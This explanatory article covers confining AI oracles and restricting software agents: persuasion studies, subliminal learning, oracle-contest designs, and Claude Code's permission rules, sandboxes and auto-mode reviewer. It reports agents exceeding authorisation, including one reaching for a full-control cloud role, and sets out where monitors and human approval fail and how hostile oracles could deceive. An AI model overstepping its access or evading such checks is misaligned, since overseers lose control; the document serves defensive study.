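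Armstrong and O'Rourke call the success rate in AI-box games surprisingly high, but three wins in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players volunteered, nothing bad could happen if they gave in, and both sides agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can study what worked. The games show that some people will release a pretend AI under those conditions, but because they allowed hours of unrestricted text, they provide no evidence about an oracle whose messages are limited.

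Larger experiments now measure persuasion directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. In the first study, the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. From the change in ratings, the researchers subtracted the change seen after a chat about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

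| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points | Lead of unrestricted AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 | 4.2 |

The last row comes closest to testing a restricted output channel. The unrestricted AI wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words per message and delayed its replies by about 92 seconds, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, but they were the most persuasive people in the study. The researchers limited length and speed together, so the result does not show which mattered more. Each limited message also contained far more information than the short codes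 that designers might check one by one, since 55 words of English take more than 2,000 bits at eight bits per character.

The limit seems to have worked by reducing the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the limited one about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that it had lied.

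Studies disagree about how much conversation adds to an AI's persuasiveness. *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring to the reader persuaded people much more than a single generic message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations changed British participants' opinions roughly 40 to 50% more than a 200-word message did. If the larger estimate is right, limiting an oracle to one message would remove about a third of the persuasive effect.

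Changes in opinion mostly fade. In the *Levers* study, 36 to 42% of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Fading offers less protection where a single decision is enough, as it would be for releasing an oracle. In another of their experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over a neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation, but the charity had already received the original donations.

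Covert persuasion has looked much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation changed them by 0.36. On a yes/no question about the policy, the changes were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, so its small effect may partly reflect few opportunities to argue.

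Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success at persuading people in experiments has not carried over to politics. In one campaign during the 2026 US midterm elections, chatbots texted voters, and only 1.7% replied. Tadepalli attributes this to attention, which study participants agree to pay and voters usually do not. This is less reassuring for oracles, because their operators ask them questions and want to read the replies. However, the participants in these studies were discussing politics or charity, and none had the job of keeping an AI confined.

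Limiting an answer's content might help when limiting its length does not. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI could strengthen belief in the theory as well as weaken it, but an instruction to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead. The instruction works only if the model follows it, so a possibly hostile oracle would also need a separate check on its claims.

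### Advice and code that nobody can check

People usually consult an oracle about things they don't know, which makes its advice hard to judge. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals take a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, even though the agent wasn't hostile. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and finished less of the test as a result.

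Code from a hostile oracle could pass every test its users run and still contain a trap. Suppose a program takes a 64-bit number and misbehaves for only one value. There are about 18 billion billion inputs, so a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 585 years to test them all. Formally proving that the program does what its users want would be much faster, but they would first have to state precisely what they want. A reviewer might also spot the trap by reading the code, if it is short and clear enough. Once someone runs the program, it can use whatever access that person gives it, even though the oracle remained confined.

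*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* proposed a way to study advice from a possibly hostile expert. Before a game, a player receives an AI adviser that is far better at chess. The adviser's goal is for the player either to win or to lose, and the player knows only the probability of each. At that probability, the player would do worse by always following the advice than by always ignoring it, so they have to judge each suggestion. The player chooses a move before hearing the advice and may then switch to a suggested one, which shows how much influence the adviser has. Experimenters could vary the length of the messages, allow questions, or find out how likely the adviser must be to be friendly for players to benefit from listening.

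A hostile adviser would have to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly, and might give sound advice at first to gain the player's trust. A friendly adviser may also struggle to convince the player, because the best move may look strange and a hostile adviser can offer any explanation that a friendly one can. Even an unreliable adviser is sometimes worth following. If a prize is behind one of ten doors and the player has no other information, a guess succeeds 10% of the time. Following an adviser who knows where the prize is and has a 15% chance of being friendly raises this to 15%, even if a hostile adviser would always name an empty door.

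The plan was to train AI advisers first and bring in human players later. In 2023, users of LessWrong tried a related version with people in every role. A weaker player took advice from stronger ones, some of whom were secretly trying to make the player lose. They played too few games to show whether a careful player can benefit from such advice.

Answers may also pass on traits that no human reader could find in them, if another AI model learns from them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that broke a strict format and trained a "student" model on about 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

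Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave harmful replies to almost 10% of ordinary questions.

The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same underlying model or closely matching ones, and it generally failed between different model families. The student also has to train on the numbers, since reading them in a prompt did not pass on the preference. Cloud and colleagues helped explain this by proving that if both models start with the same internal settings, a sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. A person who reads one number from an oracle does not run this risk, but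 a company that trains a related model on thousands of the oracle's numeric answers might, and a filter that checks only the answers' format or apparent meaning would not prevent it.

### Misuse by the person asking

An honest oracle may still help someone with bad intentions. Limits on individual answers offer little protection, because the user and the oracle can cooperate. A user who wants a harmful 2,000-character text can get it one bit at a time, much as the owner in Christiano's scheme gets a proof from the genies. This takes 16,000 yes/no questions, which a simple program could ask automatically. Limiting the number of questions would prevent this, as would an oracle that recognises the purpose and refuses.

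Refusing is harder when good and bad users ask the same thing. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 would not suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy. When the researchers claimed that a coworker might be planning to make them unhappy, it listed tactics to watch for, which a bully could use just as well.

They then asked whether a cleverer answer could help only the well-meaning user. In their model, a defender and an attacker play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and an AI gives advice that both can read. They proved that, in almost all games of this kind, if the advice always lets the defender find their best strategy, it always lets the attacker find theirs too. Once the attacker knows the defender's best strategy, they can find the best attack by solving a set of linear equations. The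 proof assumes that the attacker can solve these equations and can compute anything the defender can.

A simpler example concerns information rather than computing power. A treasure is in one of two places, and both players choose where to look. If only one player chooses the right place, that player gets the whole treasure. Otherwise, they share it equally. Without advice, each expects half. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender expects three quarters. If it tells both players, each expects half.

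Under the theorem, the AI cannot fully help the defender without fully helping the attacker, but partial help can sometimes favour one side. Mattsson and colleagues describe another game in which revealing some of the facts benefits only the defender, while revealing all of them does not. The theorem also does not apply if the AI can tell who is asking and answer that person privately. For example, a system that gives detailed advice about dangerous drug combinations only to logged-in pharmacists can be more helpful than one that must give everyone the same answer, as long as nobody else gets a pharmacist's password.

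## Why did practice move from answering questions to acting?

Limits on an oracle's answers also restrict what honest users can ask, and someone has to carry out every step the oracle recommends. Suppose repairing a faulty program takes 200 steps, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a test. If a person spends one minute carrying out each step the oracle suggests and typing in the result, the repair takes more than three hours of that person's time. An agent with access to the files does the same work without needing a person to carry out each step.

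### Which questions can a restricted oracle take?

Stuart Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to ask a restricted oracle. Entrants could choose the low-bandwidth oracle or the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong acknowledged that both designs gained safety by restricting users, who could no longer ask whatever they wanted or have long discussions to clarify terms.

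After seeing some of the entries, he spelled out the rules. Entrants had to say how long an episode would last and how to calculate the oracle's reward by the end of it. The oracle could run only once per episode, and people generally couldn't put the same problem to another oracle.

Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) announced that Wei Dai had won the prize for the counterfactual oracle. In one of Wei Dai's entries, the oracle predicts the best posts that will appear on an AI safety research forum in some future period. If the system hides the prediction, a program later measures how closely it resembles the posts that readers rated highest. If people see the prediction, they get the research early. Armstrong wrote that the best suggestions for this design all used the oracle to learn what people would have achieved by doing difficult work themselves. This limits what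 the oracle can contribute, because it gets no reward for an idea that no person would have had.

Two entries shared the prize for the low-bandwidth oracle. In the first, by William_S, people list possible lines of criticism of a plan for building a safe AI. The oracle picks one, and people pick another at random and spend a fixed time thinking about both. The oracle gets its reward if its choice proves more useful.

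In the second, by Wei Dai, the oracle names a location and a place to look there, such as a basement or a browser history, for evidence of the most serious crime in progress or being planned. Investigators search it, and the reward depends on what they find. This is "low-bandwidth" only in a loose sense. Dividing the world's land into squares ten metres across gives about 1.5 trillion locations. With eight possible places to look in each, one answer carries about 43 bits, which allows far too many possible answers for anyone to check them all in advance.

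Both winning entries, and another about finding the most serious bug in a piece of software, suit problems where the hard part is knowing where to look. People can judge the result once the oracle has pointed to it.

Open scientific questions did badly. One entrant wanted to ask what the first self-replicating molecule on Earth was and which kind of fusion power would bring the best economic return. Armstrong referred the entrant to the rules on episodes and scoring. A laboratory could show that a molecule copies itself, but not that it was the first to do so. Another entrant asked for the most useful advice that would fit in a set number of characters, and got the same reply. People might particularly want a superhuman adviser for such questions, but there is no ready way to score the answers on time.

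The contest also exposed a flaw in the counterfactual design. Suppose people ask the oracle to predict the message they will write a week from now if they don't see its answer. In the world where they don't see it, a hostile AI might take over during that week and write the message. The oracle would accurately predict the AI's message, and people in our world would read it. If people use several oracles whose prediction periods overlap, a message could pass back through them from many years ahead. A user called cousin_it won $150 for finding this "bucket chain". A partial remedy that came out of the discussion was to stop using oracles for a full prediction period after every hidden answer. That would break the chain, but a message could still travel back a single step.

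### The argument over tools and agents

Seven years before the contest, Holden Karnofsky had argued that developers need not build anything that has to be boxed. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a research group, then called the Singularity Institute, for neglecting what he called "tool" AI. (He was at the time co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.)

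Karnofsky compared two kinds of program, tools and agents. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains the calculation to its user, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can build a tool wherever they can separate the calculation from the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. Its scoring doesn't depend on whether the driver follows the route, so the scoring creates no incentive to mislead anyone. Karnofsky thought almost all existing software worked as a tool and expected general AI to do so as well.

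A tool's own advice could undermine this arrangement. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* points out that a planning tool has to make the best use of its owner's resources, and the tool itself may be the most effective of them. If a shop owner asks for the cheapest way to run the shop, the best plan might begin by letting the AI run it. An owner who followed that plan would turn the tool into an agent, even though it had only answered a question.

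Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete AIs that only answer questions. The first is economic. When engineers speed up one part of a process, the parts they haven't improved take up a larger share of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, faster software can never make the system more than twice as fast.

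Suppose an AI takes 60 minutes to prepare a report and a person takes 6 minutes to check it. Dropping the check saves about 9% of the total time. If the AI becomes ten times faster, it prepares the report in 6 minutes, and dropping the check saves half the total time. Removing the person therefore becomes more tempting as the AI gets faster.

The person may also stop contributing much. Branwen describes chess tournaments where people played with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

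Branwen's second reason is that agents should be better at learning. A system that can act can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on a problem. Branwen adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can decline to act when acting doesn't help. Branwen notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop. The proof also compares only performance, so a user who cares about rare disasters could accept it and still choose the tool. Branwen allows that regulation and fear of such disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

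Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people want particular services from AI, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every ability. If AI could also develop new services on request, the collection would eventually cover everything a general, self-improving agent could do, so he saw little practical reason to build such an agent.

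Some of Drexler's services act in the world, such as those that drive cars. He wanted to avoid a single system that modifies itself and pursues broad goals of its own. Developers could test the parts of a service separately, limit the information each part receives and have competing systems check one another's proposals. But Drexler saw no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents. He also thought the services would make general agents easier to build, and that someone would probably build one unless others prevented it.

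Each of the three was partly right. Karnofsky's separation between calculating and executing still exists in the harness, which can either display a model's proposal or carry it out. But a customer can switch between the two in a minute, so whether a system is a tool or an agent depends on its settings. Drexler was right that people would mostly give agents bounded jobs, but he expected many specialised components, whereas a single product such as Manus now does several kinds of work.

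Branwen's economic prediction has held up best. The claim about learning is harder to judge, because language models acquired a great deal of ability just by predicting text. Branwen notes how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could imitate agents after this training. The ability that models gained from predicting text thus made it easier to build agents.

### One developer's box does not bind another

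Even a perfect box confines only the system inside it. If one laboratory limits its oracle to five bits per answer, a rival can still release an agent with internet access, and may win the first laboratory's customers by doing so.

Karnofsky considered the objection that developers would build agents to gain power before their competitors. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore theories about how to give an AI safe goals, so security measures were needed to stop people from launching unsafe agents. With this reply he defended tools against the rival strategy of shaping goals, but conceded that building tools is not enough.

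Drexler thought the image of an AI in a box with humanity outside was misleading. Many groups develop AI, and they can run many copies of each system, so he found it hard to imagine more AI capability inside a box than in the world around it. He saw some advantage in this, since people could use other systems of similar ability to help manage a dangerous one.

A confined oracle could still make a difference if its owner had a lead over everyone else and used its answers to prepare defences against other people's agents. But the owner would be in a hurry and would have good reason to ask more questions and allow longer answers. During the contest, cousin_it similarly argued that limiting oracles to short, separate prediction periods would need worldwide coordination, and that people would be tempted to break the limit to get more power.

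Some people inside the leading companies want common rules, partly for this reason. In September 2026, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up the company's research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at the same time that the acceleration was creating new dangers. Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Unlike a company's decision to restrict its own system, a mandatory rule could also bind its competitors.

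### How much work agents do

By 2026, agents were doing a substantial part of the work at the companies that make them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours. Results varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

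OpenAI's research organisation also ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day a person worked. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures how long the agents ran, so it doesn't mean research went three times faster. It does show why people stopped relaying each step, since one researcher could hardly type in the results of three agents' work all day. None of these figures compares agents with the same models limited to answering questions, so they show how widely OpenAI uses agents but not how much it gains from letting them act.

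Anthropic has explained its own change of policy by weighing risks against benefits. In *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), its engineers write that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine. They divide the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage, or *blast radius*, grows as agents become more capable and get more access. The benefits lost by not deploying agents grow too, because agents can do work that once required a person or a team. The engineers conclude that the calculation "tips heavily toward adoption", provided that companies can make the products safe.

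The net benefit of letting an agent act can grow even while the expected damage increases. Suppose an early agent does work worth $20 per run and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10,000 of damage. Its expected damage is $10, so the net benefit is $10. A later agent does work worth $500 per run and has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 million of damage. Its expected damage is $100, ten times the early agent's, but the net benefit is $400.

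The same calculation can favour the company and harm others if the company keeps the $500 while its customers or strangers bear part of the damage. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Even so, in April 2026 it held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the blast radius too high.

### Scientist AI

Some researchers still argue that the most capable systems should not be agents. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world but have no goal of changing it. Its safety would come chiefly from its design and training, so its answers would not have to be short or come from a fixed list.

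LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the idea. In a non-technical overview, Damiano Fornasiere, Oliver Richardson and colleagues at LawZero argue that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome over another. They describe three pillars of agency, including affordances and goal-directedness. Companies that limit an agent's tools are restricting its affordances, whereas LawZero wants to remove its goals.

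Karnofsky had assumed that a tool would have no goals because nobody would program any into it. Bengio's team is less confident about systems that learn. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that a system trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes may become goal-directed without its designers intending it. If it did, a developer who left out the step that carries out actions would have an oracle that could still pursue hidden aims through its answers. In July 2026, the team released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which sets out a mathematical framework for a system that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own.

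Scientist AI might not have to compete with agents directly. LawZero (2025) lists safety guardrails among the system's intended uses, along with scientific research and drug discovery. For example, when an agent asks to delete a folder, Scientist AI could estimate the probability of serious harm, and an ordinary program could block the request if the estimate exceeded 1%. The agent would still do the work, and Scientist AI would supply only the estimate. The guardrail would help only if its estimates were accurate for unfamiliar actions and fast enough that customers didn't switch it off.

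Scientist AI is at a much earlier stage than commercial agents. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero described as essential for training and evaluating its core components at scale. Those evaluations could provide evidence on Branwen's claim that a system that cannot act will also be less intelligent.

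## How are a software agent's affordances restricted?

Companies that let an agent act have to decide what it can reach and who can stop it. Most of these decisions take effect when the agent tries to use a tool, so they are easiest to understand by following one attempt from start to finish.

### The path of a tool call

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find out why an online shop charges the wrong postage. The agent would next run the shop's tests, one of which downloads a price list from a courier's website.

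The harness has given the model a list of tools and the inputs each one accepts. The model picks the tool that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and produces a request containing the tool's name and the command. At this point, the only safeguard is the model's training, which may lead it to decline a harmful task.

The harness then checks the request. Anthropic's documentation gives the order:

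1. The harness runs any *hooks*, small programs that the customer has written to inspect requests. A hook can refuse the request.
2. It looks for a matching deny rule, which also refuses the request.
3. It looks for a matching ask rule, which sends the request to a person, or to a program that answers for them.
4. It applies the permission mode that the user or an administrator has chosen. One mode approves file edits inside the project, another approves almost everything, and *auto mode* passes many requests to a second model.
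5. It looks for a matching allow rule, which approves the request.
6. If nothing has settled the matter, it asks the person or program from step 3.

A deny rule blocks a request even if an earlier check, such as a hook, has approved it. The main exception is a kind of plug-in called a mod, which can override deny rules if no organisation manages the user's settings or account.

No rule covers the shop's tests, so the harness shows the developer the command and waits. The developer can approve it once, approve all similar commands in future, or refuse. In auto mode, the second model would decide instead. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, that model receives the user's messages and the agent's requests but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. It doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls either, because an attacker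 might have hidden instructions in them.

If the developer has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system still limits the command as it runs, even after the developer has approved it. The tests can write files inside the project folder, but they can't write to the developer's other documents. The test that contacts the courier reaches a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox through which all the command's network traffic must pass. The courier's website is not on the list of permitted sites, so the proxy holds the connection until the developer decides whether to allow it.

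Finally, the harness returns the output to the model, which proposes its next step. In auto mode, another check first scans the output and adds a warning if it finds signs of *prompt injection*, text from an outside source that an AI system wrongly treats as instructions. Refusals also go back to the model as results. When the second model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness stops the agent and consults the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

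Anthropic points out that the harness, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Telling an agent never to touch the customer database makes an attempt less likely, but if the agent tries anyway, a deny rule makes the harness block it.

### Least privilege

The main principle for choosing these limits is least privilege, which means giving each program and user only the privileges needed for their work. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) included it among eight design principles for shared computers, as a way to limit the damage from an accident or error. The paper describes an airline whose reservation clerks can make and cancel bookings for passengers they can name, while only boarding staff can print a flight's passenger list. If the police ask a clerk for the list, the clerk has to refer them to someone more senior.

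Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to start from no access and then list what is permitted. If someone leaves out a permission, a user soon finds that something doesn't work and complains, whereas a gap in a list of bans may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

Least privilege is harder to apply to a software agent than to an airline clerk. The airline knows what work its clerks do, but whoever sets an agent's limits has to guess which files, commands and websites it will need for a task such as finding a postage error.

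### Tools and rules

The simplest way to restrict an agent is to withhold a tool. An agent that sorts customers' letters, for instance, needs neither a shell nor an email account. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes it from the list the model receives. But another tool may provide the same ability. Anthropic warns that an agent without a web-fetching tool can still reach the web if it can run shell commands, because several common commands also fetch pages.

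Rules give finer control over the tools that remain. A broad ban overrides a narrow permission, so if a company denies all commands for its cloud provider, an employee can't make an exception for one that only lists files. Administrators can set rules that users cannot override. A project downloaded from the internet may come with its own rules. Claude Code applies the project's bans immediately, but its permissions only after the user confirms they trust the folder.

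Rules about shell commands are less reliable because they match the text of the command. A ban on a program can miss it when the command is written differently or when a script runs the program, so Anthropic says that such a ban "isn't a security boundary around the program". Permissions can also allow more than they seem to. An agent that may run any Python program can do almost anything, because it can write the program first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that many of these rules were about as broad. Auto mode sets aside the broadest ones so that the second model still checks the commands.

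### Credentials

An agent can do whatever its passwords and access keys permit, so a key with fewer permissions limits what it can do at every service that accepts that key. With a key that only lets it read a shop's database, the agent can look up what a customer paid for postage but can't change the price. Anthropic writes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that can change live data.

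Agents don't always limit themselves to the access a task needs. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

A developer can also let an agent use a credential that it cannot read. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this setup for Claude Code when it runs in the cloud and saves its work to GitHub, a site that stores code. The sandbox holds only a substitute credential, which a proxy outside the sandbox accepts. The proxy checks the request, for example to confirm that the agent is changing only its assigned branch (a separate line of work), then attaches the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub. An attacker who took control of the agent could not steal the real credential from the sandbox.

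### Files and network connections

By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The commands can read almost everything on the computer. Anthropic acknowledges that this includes files that hold passwords, unless the user lists those files as off limits.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, offers three settings for a shared folder: read only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. The no-delete setting would suit an agent that files invoices, since the agent could add and correct documents but not remove them, although it could still overwrite an invoice with nonsense.

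Some files need protection even inside a folder where the agent may write. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that a user's current permissions are not enough to determine whether the user could read a file, because the user might be able to change those permissions, or change who may change them. The same problem arises if an agent can edit its own settings. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to the files that hold its permission rules, and to others that could make the harness run new code outside the sandbox. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, this keeps the agent's reachable capabilities closer to its contextual ones.

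Claude Code's sandbox restricts *egress*, the network traffic that leaves it. Commands in the sandbox have no direct route to the network and must go through a proxy, which permits only the destinations on an *allowlist* that starts empty. By default, the proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it can check where data is going but not what the data is.

An allowlist grants more than it appears to. After files left Cowork through an approved site, Anthropic began to treat each allowlist entry as permission to use every function the site offers. If the courier's website has a public message board, an agent allowed to fetch the price list may also be able to post customers' addresses on it.

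File limits and network limits also depend on each other. An agent that can read a password file and contact any website can send the passwords out. If its network access is limited but it can change any file, it may be able to remove the network limit by altering the system. Saltzer and Schroeder called the underlying problem "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program work with data while ensuring that it cannot release the data.

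### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

A process sandbox, such as the one in Claude Code, restricts a program that runs on the user's normal operating system. A *container* gives the program its own files and software but shares the host computer's *kernel*, the core of the operating system that controls access to the hardware. A *virtual machine* behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel. Willison (2026), in *A field guide to sandboxes for AI*, recommends a guide by Luis Cardoso that draws this distinction. The distinction matters because an attacker who takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to get through another layer to reach the host.

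Stronger isolation usually takes more work. In July 2026, an engineer at Scott Logic, a software consultancy, compared the options for coding agents. A process sandbox needs little preparation because the developer's tools stay where they are. Containers isolate the agent better, but moving a complicated development setup into one can take a lot of work or be impractical. The engineer also noted that agents need access to remote services, such as the team's code repository and its list of open tasks. Even if a container protects the laptop well, an agent with all this access may have most of the developer's own privileges.

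### Limits on time, spending and number of actions

Developers can also limit how long an agent runs or how much it does. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a cap on how many steps in a row the model can take with tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search. When the model reaches the cap, the run pauses, and the customer's program either resumes it or ends it. For most other tools, the customer's program runs the whole loop, so it can also enforce any time or spending limit the customer chooses.

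Spending caps work best against mistakes that build up slowly. If an agent got stuck and repeated a two-cent search every second, it would spend $576 over eight hours. A $20 cap would stop it after 1,000 searches, in less than 17 minutes. The cap resembles a limit on the number of questions people may ask an oracle, but it protects against less, because an agent may need only one action to delete a database.

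### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve each action is less safe than it sounds, because people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of them, and in August it put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, since most requests are harmless.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment that gives more direct evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code. At one point in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment, so developers may be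 more careful with their own code, but the lower refusal rate later in sessions is consistent with approval fatigue.

A sandbox reduces the number of requests, because the actions it contains no longer need a person's approval. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, requests fell by 84%. Fewer requests should help people stay attentive, although the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

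People seem to take more care over larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably poor rather than dangerous, but the rejections show that users read the plans.

The alternative is automated review by a second model. In its May account, Anthropic says that auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases from its own staff, and the second model missed about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 91%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

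The quick first check in Anthropic's auto mode missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Anthropic added a slower check that reconsiders whatever the quick one flags, which reduced the false alarms to about 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for critical systems.

### Hard boundaries and probabilistic checks

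Any person or model reviewing an agent's actions can misjudge them, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with repeated attempts. If a reviewer catches 83% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, it has a 57% chance of catching all of three attempts and a 16% chance of catching all of ten. In practice its errors may not be independent, because a reviewer that misjudges one request may misjudge similar ones. Anthropic cites a prompt injection test in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first try, but 5 to 6% of the time when attackers could adapt over 100 tries.

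A hard boundary doesn't weaken with repeated attempts. If a password is not in the sandbox and nothing inside can fetch it, the agent will not find it however many times it tries. The agent's reason for trying makes no difference either, as with a low-bandwidth oracle's list of permitted answers.

A boundary can fail if its software has a flaw or its owner sets it too wide. It also allows harmful actions within its limits as well as useful ones. If an agent may edit the project folder, the operating system will let it fix the postage error or ruin every file there. A reviewer can usually tell these actions apart, so companies use boundaries and reviewers together.

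A hard boundary also becomes probabilistic if it allows exceptions, because it is then only as reliable as the decisions to grant them. By default, when a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside, and either the user or the second model decides, depending on the mode. Users and administrators can turn this option off.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different combination of these limits in each of its three main products.

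| Design | Where the agent's code runs | What the agent could damage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container (claude.ai) | Anthropic's servers | The container | No access to the user's own folders |
| Sandbox with human approval (Claude Code) | The user's computer | The project folder | The user must understand commands |
| Local virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The shared folder | Slower start, and less visibility for security staff |

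In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a container that exists for one session. The user's computer isn't involved, so the container mainly protects Anthropic's systems from the code and protects customers from one another. It also limits what Claude can do, because the workspace doesn't carry over to the next session.

Claude Code has to work on the developer's own files. At first, it could read files freely but needed approval to change them, run commands or use the network. Users showed signs of approval fatigue within weeks, and Anthropic then added a sandbox. Anthropic considers some reliance on human approval reasonable because most users are developers who can understand what a command would do.

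Cowork's users are mostly office workers, and Anthropic does not expect them to judge shell commands. Cowork's virtual machine therefore enforces a boundary that is always on. The virtual machine has access only to the folder the user has chosen and Claude's own settings folder. The user's passwords stay outside it, and each session gets a limited credential that can expire or be cancelled without affecting the user's own login. If the user connects Cowork to other services, the agent can reach those too.

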